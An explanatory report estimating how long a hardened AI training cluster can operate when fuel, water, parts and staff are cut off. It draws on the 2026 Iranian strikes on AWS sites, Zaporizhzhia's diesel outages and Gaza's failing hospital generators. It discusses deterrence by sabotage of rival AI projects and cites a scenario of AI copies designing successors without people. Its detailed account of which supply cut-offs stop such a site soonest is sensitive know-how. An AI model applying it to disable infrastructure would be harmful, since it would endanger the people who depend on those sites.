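# Sustaining a hardened AI cluster under siege: fuel, water, parts and staff

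## What a hardened AI cluster still needs from outside

A hardened AI cluster is a data center for training artificial intelligence, built underground or reinforced so that its computers survive an attack. Rock, concrete and air defense can keep out blast and fragments, but the computers still need electricity, cooling and staff to replace failed parts. A cluster can survive an attack undamaged and later stop because fuel, water, parts or staff no longer arrive. Its endurance is how long it can run without new supplies or staff.

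### How a training cluster works

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Most of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do quickly. A large model does not fit into the memory of one GPU, so developers spread the work over many. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026) explains that this can also shorten a job from months to days or weeks.

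In clusters built on Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, each server usually holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors and memory, and several servers share a rack, a tall steel cabinet. Cables and switches join the racks into a network. Longer connections carry signals as light through glass fiber, with a plug-in module called an optical transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. Newer racks hold so many chips that air alone no longer cools them well. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, put an AI rack at over 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a conventional server rack. In these newer racks, a liquid loop carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger, and another circuit carries it outdoors to cooling towers or fans.

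All the GPUs train the same model in sync. In each step, which lasts seconds, every GPU uses its own share of the data to calculate how the parameters should change. The GPUs then add up their results over the network, and all of them apply the same update. The next step cannot begin until that sum is complete, so if one GPU dies, a cable fails, or a pump stops cooling one rack, the whole run stops. The operators or their software then bring in a healthy server and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Any work done after that checkpoint is lost.

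A training run is a single synchronized job, whereas an ordinary cloud data center handles millions of separate jobs and can move them from a broken server to a working one. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of training on 504 GPUs, treats interruptions and restarts as normal in runs that keep hundreds of GPUs in lockstep for weeks. Restarting can also be slow. When engineers trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers, a data-loading fault made start-up alone take more than eight hours.

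### What rock and concrete leave exposed

Hardening protects the computers but not their supplies, and some of the equipment that handles those supplies has to connect to the outside. A transformer needs a power line, a generator needs air and an exhaust, and a cooling tower has to release heat to the atmosphere. Vogt and Kollars list local power, water and data links as the things any data center depends on. Burial makes heat harder to remove, since rock conducts it poorly and a deep site has to carry it further before releasing it.

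The first wartime attacks on large commercial data centers came in March 2026, and the damage went well beyond the buildings. The United States and Israel had begun striking Iran on 28 February. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A drone that came down nearby also damaged a third in Bahrain. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that AWS describes its data centers as having redundant water, power, telecom and internet connections, but that its guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

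Power failed first, and the drones were not the only cause. The fire department shut off both the supply and the backup generators at one UAE site while it fought the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to switch them back on, according to company notices quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Stored fuel could not have kept the site running while the generators were shut off. Water from the firefighting also damaged equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) adds that cooling systems suffered mechanical failures, and that a shortage of replacement chips and the risk of working while strikes might resume made repairs harder.

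AWS's recovery estimates grew longer with each revision. On the first day it estimated several hours to restore connectivity, and on the next "at least a day". By 3 March it expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Further strikes followed, and in April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. (AWS divides each region into at least three zones, within 100 kilometers of each other but far enough apart that one accident should not reach them all.) AWS now expected repairs to take several months. On 15 September it said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

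AWS told Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that most customers had by then restored their backups in other regions. A training run on 100,000 GPUs has few places to move to, since hardly any other site has that many chips free. The episode is poor evidence of how long an intact bunker could last with the roads closed, because these were ordinary buildings above ground and two of them took direct hits. It is better evidence of how slow repair can be, since Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, had access to its own sites and faced no siege, yet had not brought them back after more than half a year.

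The Gulf has also seen a milder kind of cut-off, one that doesn't require an attack on a data center. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route into the Persian Gulf, has delayed some deliveries, although construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the region has continued without broad stoppages, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

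### Why governments and planners ask

The UAE is already revising plans for its largest project, a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42, an Emirati AI company. In September 2026, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the single 26-square-kilometer campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Three sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

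G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, but Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final design. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, would go ahead with some changes. Nearly everything on the list helps a site survive a strike, but only the backup power and cooling would help it keep working afterwards, and Reuters did not say how many days they would cover. Dispersal gives an attacker more sites to deal with, but each site needs its own power, cooling and staff, and a run that spans several sites also needs data links between them.

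*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, gives a more general reason to ask what a hardened cluster needs from outside. The three expect states to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that built an AI far better than humans at nearly everything could dominate the others if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Because either outcome threatens a rival's survival, they expect the rival to act before the project is complete. It could escalate from espionage to covert tampering, open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes, which the three consider probably unnecessary.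 A state that knows this should hesitate to try to build such an AI.

The argument depends on sabotage being easier than defense. Hendrycks and colleagues think hardening, the obvious reply, would fail. They write that building underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and raises total spending to several hundred billion dollars. It also makes cooling harder and later expansion nearly impossible. Insiders and hackers could still reach the project, and rivals could disrupt construction or threaten something else the state values. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses, because even a rumor of fortification could frighten a rival into acting.

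They say little about supplies other than cooling, but supplies matter to their argument. A bunker that stops within days of losing its fuel deliveries is hardly less vulnerable than a building on the surface, and a rival could halt it with pressure short of bombing, leaving time to negotiate. A bunker that could finish its run without outside supplies would remove that option. It would protect its owner but, by the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, alarm everyone else.

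The Gulf strikes fit this theory only in part. They show that a state will hit data centers in a war, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon for its support of the US military, as Haranas reports, not to hold back an AI project. Other attacks and threats followed the same pattern. An Oracle data center in Dubai was damaged about a month after the first strikes, and Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets.

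### The reference site and three levels of cut-off

Endurance depends on size, so the estimates assume a reference site with 100,000 H100-class GPUs. It draws 150 megawatts in total, or 1.5 kilowatts per GPU. The chip uses up to 0.7 kilowatts of that, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling use the remainder. By Vogt and Kollars's rule of thumb for households, 150 megawatts would supply between 110,000 and 150,000 American homes. Results for a 1-gigawatt site with the same kind of equipment would be about 6.7 times as large.

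The reference site takes in about 3,600 megawatt-hours of electricity on an ordinary day, and practically all of it leaves as heat. If the site cools by evaporating water, it takes in several thousand cubic meters of water a day and discharges a smaller amount, heavy with minerals. If the grid fails and diesel generators take over, trucks must bring roughly a million liters of fuel a day. Spare parts need far less room, with each percentage point of annual GPU replacement adding 1,000 chips a year, or almost three a day. The site also needs replacement cables, transceivers, pumps and filters, and failed parts go back to the manufacturer. Software, instructions and data come in over fiber, and logs, results and copies of checkpoints go out. Technicians arrive and leave in shifts. They need food, drinking water and air, and their sewage and rubbish must be taken away.

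A siege can stop some of this traffic or all of it:

| Level of cut-off | What still crosses the boundary | What the site must have inside |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted supply | Deliveries and grid power, but late or irregularly | Enough of everything to bridge the longest gap |
| No deliveries | Air, heat and water, in exchange with the surroundings | Its own source of power, and fuel, parts, food and staff for the whole period |
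| Fully sealed | Nothing, including air and waste heat | All of these, with breathable air and a heat sink |

A heat sink is whatever finally absorbs the waste heat. For most data centers it is the atmosphere or a river. A fully sealed site would have to use something within its own walls, such as a reservoir, a store of ice or the rock itself.

For every level the same rule gives the endurance T, in days:

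T = min (S / c), taken over all indispensable stocks

A stock of size S lasts S/c days if the site uses an amount c each day, and the site can hold out only until its first essential stock runs out. Suppose a site has enough diesel for 20 days, food for 120 and transceivers for 300. Its endurance is 20 days. Doubling the food would not change that, but doubling the diesel would raise it to 40 days. After that, it makes sense to spend money on whichever stock would run out first at the time.

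The rule needs adjusting in some cases. When supply is interrupted but not cut off, c is the daily use minus the average daily delivery. If deliveries keep up with use on average, the stock only has to cover the longest gap between them. For waste heat, S is the heat that the sink can still absorb and c is the heat that flows into it each day, so the run ends when the sink is full. A service that the site cannot store, such as a fire department's permission to switch on the power, counts as a stock of zero.

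Rationing is less useful than it sounds. If a run needs W GPU-days of computing and n GPUs are working, it lasts W/n days. Let a be the power that the site needs whatever the chips are doing, for lighting, pumps and the like, and b the power for each working GPU. Total energy use is then proportional to

(a + b·n) × W/n = W × (b + a/n),

which goes up as n goes down. Assume for illustration that 15 of the 150 megawatts are fixed. A run of 100 days at full size takes 360 gigawatt-hours. With half the GPUs it lasts 200 days and takes 396, about a tenth more, and the staff eat for twice as long. Switching off chips stretches the days that a stock lasts but not the amount of training it pays for. There are partial exceptions. Chips at lower clock speeds use less energy per calculation, and a site that can shed only so much heat per day may have no choice but to slow down.

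### How long a run lasts

Whether 20 or 200 days is a long time depends on how long the training run takes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the closest match to the reference site in number of chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days, which is a press estimate, not an OpenAI figure. Astra's chips were a generation newer than the H100, in racks of 72 that draw around 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would need over 190 megawatts before cooling. Infobae expects a successor on 400,000 GPUs to need about 1.2 gigawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 cluster already has about 550,000 GPUs, by Hardwareluxx's count. The reference site is therefore no longer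 at the upper end of cluster sizes, and the results for 1 gigawatt are closer to what the largest developers are now building.

Smaller runs can be much shorter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose main training stage took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Only 77% of that time went into steps that counted toward the finished model, a share called goodput. The lost time included 1.7 days spent on other work. At the same goodput, 90 days of useful computing would take 117 days, and a besieged site would use fuel and food on all of them.

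Runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, found from 38 leading language models that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated a ceiling, which comes from economics and not from engineering. A developer who wants the best possible model on a given date can start now with present chips and methods, or wait and start with better ones. Say that these improvements make computing more effective at a continuous rate r per year. A run of L years that ends on the chosen date must start L years earlier, with tools that much older, and the training it achieves is proportional to

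L × e^(−rL),

which is largest at L = 1/r. Epoch AI's central figures are a threefold gain per year from better algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from cheaper hardware, together about fourfold. That makes r about 1.4 and the longest sensible run 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend continues, runs reach that length around May 2027, though the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation assumes smooth progress. It also fits a besieged cluster less well, because such a cluster cannot buy the newer chips. With algorithms alone in the formula the optimum moves to about eleven months.

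A site that can hold out for four months could therefore finish a training run as long as today's frontier runs even if it were cut off on the first day, and a site that can hold out for nine months could finish nearly any run that made economic sense to start. If the cut-off is equally likely at any moment during the run, half the run remains on average, or 45 to 60 days for a run like Astra's.

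These figures apply to a training run that ends, and the industry is moving away from such runs in several ways. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software strengthens whatever led to good scores. This stage has no fixed body of text to get through, so developers can continue it for as long as it is worthwhile. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) examined OpenAI's published figures for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to what came after pretraining. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so long synchronized runs are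 still in use.

The named run is also a late and fairly small part of the work. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, describe it as the last step, after running experiments at many scales, generating synthetic data and training unreleased models. AI systems increasingly do this research themselves. By October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could lead to 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed, designing their own successors without people. They suppose that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

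If algorithms improve ten times as fast, the formula for the longest sensible run gives about one month instead of 8.6. A besieged cluster with algorithms improving at that rate would do many short runs, each building on the one before. Every extra day of fuel would allow another day of research, so the cluster would not need to last until a particular date.

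## Electricity: fuel, generators, gas and reactors

The reference site uses 3,600 megawatt-hours of electricity a day, and its computers stop within a fraction of a second if the supply fails. A site that loses the grid has to keep running through the first minutes, which ordinary data centers do routinely. It then has to fuel its own power plant for as long as the cut-off lasts, which few data centers could do for more than a few days.

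### The first minutes without the grid

Most data centers keep batteries between the grid and the servers, in a system called an uninterruptible power supply. When the grid fails, the batteries take over within milliseconds and can carry the full load for perhaps five to fifteen minutes. Meanwhile, a controller starts the diesel generators, which reach full speed in ten to fifteen seconds. The generators synchronize their alternating current, and a transfer switch connects the site to them instead of the grid. The load moves over in blocks, because a sudden full load would slow the engines and could stall them. Pumps and fans have to start early, since liquid-cooled chips overheat quickly once the liquid stops moving. After a minute or two, the generators carry the whole site and recharge the batteries. Each engine burns fuel from a small day tank beside it, and pumps refill the day tanks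 from the bulk store.

Training is a difficult load for a private power plant because the GPUs work in lockstep. They all pause for the network at once, so demand can swing by tens of megawatts within seconds. A national grid absorbs such swings, but a row of engines speeds up and slows down with them. The site has to smooth the load with batteries or make the GPUs do useless work during the pauses, which burns extra fuel.

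Emergency diesel generators at American nuclear plants fail to start roughly three to five times per thousand attempts, according to data collected by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reference site would need 60 engines of 2.5 megawatts each, so at least one would fail to start in about one grid failure in five. A few spare engines solve this. Faults in the connections between generator and load can be worse. In October 2025 the steel shelter over the destroyed Chornobyl reactor lost grid power for some 16 hours and could not draw on emergency diesels for about three of them, according to *Update 318* (2025), a bulletin on Ukraine's nuclear sites from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

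Some training clusters have very little backup. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) describes a type of building that the company puts up quickly, with a metal frame under a stretched membrane. All its power comes through a single switch. Meta's engineers accept the risk because demand for computing has outrun their usual construction schedule. They had to cut power to one data center after an excavator damaged a pole. In September 2023, both transformers at another Meta site's substation overheated, and restoring them took three months. The servers stayed on because the older buildings there had other feeds. Even without an attack, a site with no second feed would have had to run on its own generators for those three months.

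Meta's training cluster had 129,000 GPUs on 166 megawatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, compared with the 1.5 assumed for the reference site. At Meta's ratio, the site's 100,000 GPUs would draw 129 megawatts and every fuel stock would last about a sixth longer.

Batteries cannot replace the generators for long. A shipping container of lithium batteries stores about 5 megawatt-hours, so the reference site would need 120 containers for four hours and 720 for a day. A day's worth of batteries would take up about thirty times as much room as a day's worth of diesel, and once drained they would need another power source to recharge them.

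### Diesel by the day

A liter of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a good engine and generator turn about 40% of that into electricity, or 4 kilowatt-hours. The reference site therefore burns

3,600,000 kWh ÷ 4 kWh per liter = 900,000 liters a day.

A road tanker carries about 30,000 liters, so the site needs 30 of them a day, or one every 48 minutes. A 1-gigawatt site needs 200 a day, or one every seven minutes.

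| Time without fuel deliveries | Reference site (150 MW), million liters | 1 GW site, million liters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9 | 6 |
| 30 days | 27 | 180 |
| 100 days | 90 | 600 |
| 365 days | 329 | 2,190 |

Ninety million liters (90,000 cubic meters) fits into two of the larger tanks at an oil port. Putting that much fuel underground is expensive, but the US Navy did it in the 1940s. Its Red Hill depot in Hawaii had twenty steel-lined tanks inside a volcanic ridge that could hold about 950 million liters in total. That much fuel would run the reference site for nearly three years and a 1-gigawatt site for a little over five months. In 2021, a leak at the depot contaminated the drinking water of thousands of people, and the Navy had to empty the tanks.

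Fuel for 100 days would cost around $90 million at a dollar a liter, far less than the price of 100,000 GPUs. Water and microbes can get into stored diesel and produce sludge that blocks filters, but operators who filter, treat and test the fuel can keep it for years.

### How much fuel sites keep

Data centers rarely keep 100 days of fuel, because the reserve is usually meant to last through a storm or a transformer failure until a tanker arrives. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, asks for 12 hours of fuel on site. Many operators keep one to three days of fuel and sign contracts for priority deliveries, but these contracts help little if every hospital and telephone exchange in the region is calling the same suppliers.

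A bunker does not necessarily hold more fuel. The British security firm CyberFort runs a data center in a Cold War radar bunker near Sandwich in Kent, and its tanks hold enough for four days, according to DCD's *Inside the data center built to withstand a nuclear blast* (2025). The site has a 3-megawatt grid supply and three 750-kVA generators, which together can deliver perhaps 1.8 megawatts. Running at that output for four days takes about 43,000 liters, which the reference site would burn in 70 minutes. The generators stand above ground, outside the bunker. A previous owner built an underground extension for them in the 1990s but never finished fitting it out, and CyberFort may now fill it with servers.

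Nuclear plants and the US Army plan for longer outages. American nuclear plants normally store seven days of fuel for their emergency diesel generators. The Army requires its bases to be able to supply their critical missions with energy and water for 14 days. Congress has told the whole Defense Department to reach 99.9% energy availability for such missions by 2030. That allows about nine hours without power a year, but it doesn't set how long a base must hold out if the grid stays down.

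| Rule or site | Reserve, days | The same reserve at the reference site, million liters |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute standard | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| CyberFort's bunker in Kent | 4 | 3.6 |
| US nuclear plants, emergency diesels | 7 | 6.3 |
| Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, legal minimum | 10 | 9 |
| US Army, critical missions | 14 | 12.6 |

When a cut-off began, a run like Astra's would have 45 to 60 days left on average, and even the Army's 14 days would cover less than a third of that. The rules are also meant for smaller loads than the training cluster's 150 megawatts, since a base's critical missions may need only a few megawatts.

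### Natural gas

Many new AI sites plan to generate power from pipeline gas, and Meta's engineers list it as an option for clusters of 2 to 4 gigawatts. A cubic meter of natural gas at atmospheric pressure holds about as much energy as a liter of diesel, so a generator with the same 40% efficiency uses 900,000 cubic meters a day. The table above also applies to gas if its units are read as million cubic meters. Large plants that use the exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine reach 55 to 60% efficiency and would need about a third less gas.

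A pipeline removes the need for the 30 tankers a day, but it leaves the site with almost no fuel stock of its own. If someone closes a valve, a site that burns only pipeline gas can run for hours at best on the gas left in the pipe. Gas and electricity can also fail together, because some pipeline compressors and gas wells run on grid power. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts during a freeze stopped gas equipment that power stations depended on.

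Storing gas on site takes more room than storing diesel. Chilling gas to about −162 °C turns it into a liquid with one six-hundredth of the volume, but a day's supply still fills 1,500 cubic meters, compared with 900 for diesel. A hundred days' supply would need a tank of 150,000 cubic meters, about the size of one at an import terminal, and a little of the liquid boils off each day. Many gas turbines can switch to diesel, so it is cheaper to burn gas while the pipeline works and store diesel for when it fails.

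### Air and exhaust

Engines and turbines consume more oxygen than fuel by weight. The 900,000 liters of diesel burned each day weigh about 760 tonnes. Burning them takes roughly 2,600 tonnes of oxygen and produces 2,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Diesel engines draw in about twice as much air as the fuel strictly requires, so the 60 engines would take in some 22,000 tonnes of air a day, or about 210 cubic meters a second. At ten meters a second, that air needs a duct with a cross-section of about 21 square meters, the size of a small road tunnel. The hot exhaust needs a separate way out. A gas turbine of the same output takes in more air, around 400 kilograms a second.

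A site that gets no deliveries can run engines until its fuel is gone if its air shafts stay open, but running them in a fully sealed site is impractical. Some submarines carry liquid oxygen to run engines or fuel cells underwater, but they need only a few hundred kilowatts. At the reference site, the oxygen would take up about two and a half times as much space as the diesel, and the carbon dioxide would have nowhere to go. Batteries could power a sealed site for hours, but longer operation would require a nuclear reactor.

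### Zaporizhzhia: a month on diesels

The longest well-documented case of a large facility running on emergency generators in a war is the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which is on the front line and has been under Russian control since March 2022. Its six reactors have produced no power since 2022, but pumps still have to circulate water to remove heat from the fuel in the reactors and storage pools. The plant had ten external power lines before the war and only one by May 2025, which failed on 23 September 2025.

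The diesel generators started automatically, and the plant had enough fuel to run them for 20 days, according to NucNet's *IAEA confirms backup onsite power sufficient for 20 days*. Ten days later, the IAEA's *Update 318* reported that eight generators were supplying 20 to 22 megawatts. Twelve more were on standby, and the crew rotated the running engines and serviced them in turn. The generators' tanks held at least ten days of fuel, and trucks topped them up daily from an off-site depot that was also receiving deliveries. After nearly two weeks, eight generators were still running, and the IAEA's *Update 319* reported shelling about 1.25 kilometers from the site perimeter.

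The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant regained grid power after 30 days. Negotiating a local ceasefire took weeks, but repairing the main line took only a few days once technicians could reach it (World Nuclear News, *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after 30 days*). How long the fuel stock had to last depended mostly on when it was safe to send a crew.

The plant's success with its diesels is encouraging for hardened clusters, but the load was small. Thirty days at 21 megawatts is about 15,000 megawatt-hours, which the reference site uses in a little over four days. The plant burned only about four tankers of fuel a day. It also still had deliveries, so in the terms used here its supply was interrupted, not cut off.

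The plant lost its last power line again on 20 August 2026, and this time fuel deliveries had stopped too. Eight days later it had about ten days of diesel on site, the legal minimum. The depot had received no fuel since March, and fighting had delayed the shipment planned for May, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned of a complete blackout within about ten days. IAEA staff watched trucks bring in several dozen tonnes from two nearby sites, enough for about a day at the 11 megawatts the plant drew after it was reconnected.

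The crew at Zaporizhzhia ran the cooling pumps only intermittently to save generator fuel, Grossi told the IAEA's board (World Nuclear News, *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*). Technicians restored the external power line after 18 days, three of which went to the repair itself (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). By then the plant had little more than a week of fuel left.

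The next long outage began on 25 November 2026 and was the plant's 28th loss of external power in the war. Four generators started. The crew then shut down two of them, turned off the heating and stopped all the reactor cooling pumps, keeping only the pumps for two storage pools running, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). With these savings, the diesel would last more than ten days. External power returned on 5 December, after ten days, but the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said the problem of the plant's fuel reserves remained unresolved, according to Report's *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026).

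The crew could stretch the fuel this way because water in a reactor that has been off for years warms slowly, and the pumps can catch up later. A training cluster has no such margin, because turning off its pumps means turning off its chips, which pauses the training run.

### Wear, and what Gaza's hospitals ran out of

Continuous running wears engines out. Most backup generators have a standby rating, which under the usual international standard covers no more than 200 hours a year, or about eight days. The same generator can run for months at a lower output, so a site that expects a siege needs more or larger generators than an ordinary data center.

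Breakdowns come on top of that. The American nuclear data put the failure rate of an emergency diesel, once it has been running for an hour, at about one per thousand running hours. A single engine therefore has about an even chance of getting through 30 days without a failure, and about a 9% chance of getting through 100. The 60 engines of the reference site would have, on average,

60 engines × 24 hours × 0.001 = 1.4 failures a day.

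The ability to repair engines matters more than the number of spares. If the crew takes a day to repair each failed engine, between one and two are down on average, and half a dozen spares are almost always enough. If each repair takes ten days because the part has to come from another site, the average rises to 14. If nobody can repair anything, twenty spares are used up in two weeks.

These figures are rough. Nuclear operators mostly test their diesels for a day or less, so the data are a weak guide to engines that have run for months. Some recorded failures may also be minor, such as a leaking hose that a mechanic fixes within an hour. Zaporizhzhia did somewhat better than the failure rate would suggest. In the first ten days, its eight engines ran for about 1,900 hours in total, long enough to expect about two failures, but Grossi said at that point that they were working without problems.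 Regular servicing may have helped, though with so few hours it could easily have been luck.

Servicing generators also uses up supplies, chiefly lubricating oil, which carries away soot, acid and metal particles and has to be replaced before it loses its protective film. Hospitals in Gaza have shown what happens when the oil isn't replaced. They have relied on generators since Israel cut the territory's electricity in October 2023 and its only power plant stopped soon afterward.

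Nasser Hospital, the largest in southern Gaza, had a thin fuel margin. It needed 5,500 liters a day, according to an appeal on ReliefWeb, a UN information service. Israeli authorities allowed it 15,000 liters every three days (5,000 a day) and did not let it refill its main or reserve tanks. It had about 10,000 liters left. With deliveries continuing, the shortfall of 500 liters a day would have emptied that stock in 20 days. Without them, the stock would have lasted about two days, even with severe rationing.

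By 2026 generators were failing even where there was fuel. In March, *Health system failing, increasing infectious disease risk* (2026), from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, reported that a growing number of hospital generators were failing for lack of spare parts and lubricating oil while running nearly around the clock. In August OCHA said that Israel had repeatedly refused requests to bring in engine oil, although total aid volume had risen by a third in July, according to Arab News' *Israeli fuel denials risk hospital and bakery closures in Gaza, UN warns* (2026).

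In *Gaza’s hospitals and homes struggle to keep generators running* (al-Mughrabi, Alwazeer and Abu Alkas, 2026), a doctor at Nasser Hospital said that technicians should have changed the generator oil every 250 hours but were waiting about 1,000, and that one of the hospital's four generators was out of service. The doctor also said that engine oil had risen from about $3 a liter to $1,300. COGAT, the Israeli military agency that controls access to Gaza, said there was a mechanism for bringing in oil and generator parts, and that its purpose was to keep advanced equipment from Hamas.

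In late September 2026 Mohammed Zaqout, who directs hospitals at Gaza's Health Ministry, told The National (*Gaza’s hospitals face shutdown as generators fail and fuel runs short*, 2026) that the hospitals needed about 2,500 liters of oil a month and had been getting a few hundred. He said about 70% of their generators no longer worked. When the main generator at one hospital in Gaza City failed, the imaging department shut down, including the only working CT scanner in the north. Yeni Şafak's *Gaza hospitals risk generator shutdown as oil runs out* reports that in October the ministry said the oil had run out completely and warned that an engine that burns out without it may never run again, even if supplies arrive later.

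The 70% figure comes from the ministry, but UN staff and medical charities describe the same cause. Many of the machines were old before the war and some had war damage, so a new, well-kept plant would last longer under the same neglect. But the Gaza reports show that a site with fuel can still have no electricity because it lacks a much smaller quantity of another supply.

A planned site can easily store enough engine oil. If a 2.5-megawatt engine holds 500 liters and needs an oil change every 250 hours, the 60 engines of the reference site would use about 2,900 liters a day, or 0.3% of the volume of the fuel. A hundred days of oil would fill ten tankers. The labor is harder to provide, because each engine needs a change every ten and a half days, so staff would have to do about six a day, each with new filters. The site would also need air filters, injectors, belts, coolant and starter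 batteries. An engine that runs continuously for a year accumulates 8,760 hours, which is close to when many high-speed diesels need their cylinder heads rebuilt, so a site that plans to hold out for a year has to be able to overhaul its own engines.

### Reactors on site

A nuclear reactor of ordinary efficiency produces about 450 megawatts of heat to deliver 150 megawatts of electricity. At a typical yield, it consumes about 9 kilograms of uranium fuel a day, compared with 760 tonnes of diesel for generators with the same output. Large power reactors run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. The longest training run that makes economic sense is about nine months, so a fresh load of fuel would outlast it. Some small reactors are designed to run for three to ten years on one load. The US Navy's newest attack submarines carry fuel for about 33 years, but they use highly enriched uranium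 that commercial operators cannot buy.

A reactor that generates 150 megawatts of electricity also produces 300 megawatts of waste heat, which adds to the cooling problem. It also needs licensed operators, engineers and guards, whom the site has to house and feed.

A reactor also does not remove the need for diesels. One that has just shut down still gives off about 7% of its full heat, some 30 megawatts here, and about half a percent a day later. Older designs need pumps to carry this heat away, which is why Zaporizhzhia's diesels matter so much even though none of its reactors is running. Many newer designs rely on natural circulation instead, but they still need some power for instruments and restarting. After a sudden shutdown from high power, a reactor may be unable to restart for a day or more, because xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up and then has to decay.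 The average American reactor shuts down unexpectedly less than once a year, so most 100-day runs would not include such a shutdown. A site would need several smaller reactors, or diesel for a few days, to be sure of keeping its power through one.

Underground reactors have run for decades. The Soviet Union built three inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia to make plutonium, and the last of them also supplied the nearby town with heat and electricity until 2010. Sweden ran a small one in a rock cavern at Ågesta, near Stockholm, from 1964 to 1974. Both sites needed outside water for cooling.

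Few small power reactors are in service. Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, a barge with two 35-megawatt reactors, has supplied the Arctic port of Pevek since 2020. A Chinese plant at Shidao Bay entered commercial operation at the end of 2023. Its two small gas-cooled reactors drive a turbine of about 200 megawatts. The plant took eleven years to build and is larger than the reference site would need.

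American projects for bases and data centers are scheduled for later. An executive order of May 2025 told the Army to have a reactor operating on a domestic base by 30 September 2028, and that October the Army launched a program called Janus to buy microreactors from private companies. Each produces up to about 20 megawatts, so the reference site would need at least eight.

Technology companies have signed contracts for reactors too. Under Google's 2024 agreement with Kairos Power, the first unit is due by 2030. Microsoft's agreement of the same year with Constellation, a power company, is meant to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that closed in 2019. That reactor will feed the public grid, and attackers could cut the power lines between it and Microsoft's data centers, so a contract of this kind would not help a site under siege.

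### Can a bunker run for years?

Companies that sell bunkers promise much more than four days. In *Corporations dig deeper* (Jones, 2025), Larry Hall, owner of the Kansas underground shelter builder Survival Condo, says that such bunkers draw on diesel tanks, wind turbines, batteries and nuclear reactors and could keep operating for "at least a few years". Hall was pricing data centers with one to four floors of servers for cryptocurrency firms. By his count, eight companies were planning such bunkers, but the builders Jones interviewed could not point to any completed projects.

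The claim's plausibility depends almost entirely on how much power the bunker uses. Four server racks of 5 kilowatts each, the average density at CyberFort's site, need 120 liters of diesel a day. Over three years that is about 130,000 liters, or between four and five tankers, so the claim is believable if the bunker also has spare engines, oil and someone who can repair them. At 1 megawatt, three years takes 6.6 million liters, or 6,600 cubic meters. That would fill more than 40% of Survival Condo's residential bunker in Kansas, which has 54,000 square feet of floor, or about 15,000 cubic meters of space with three-meter ceilings.

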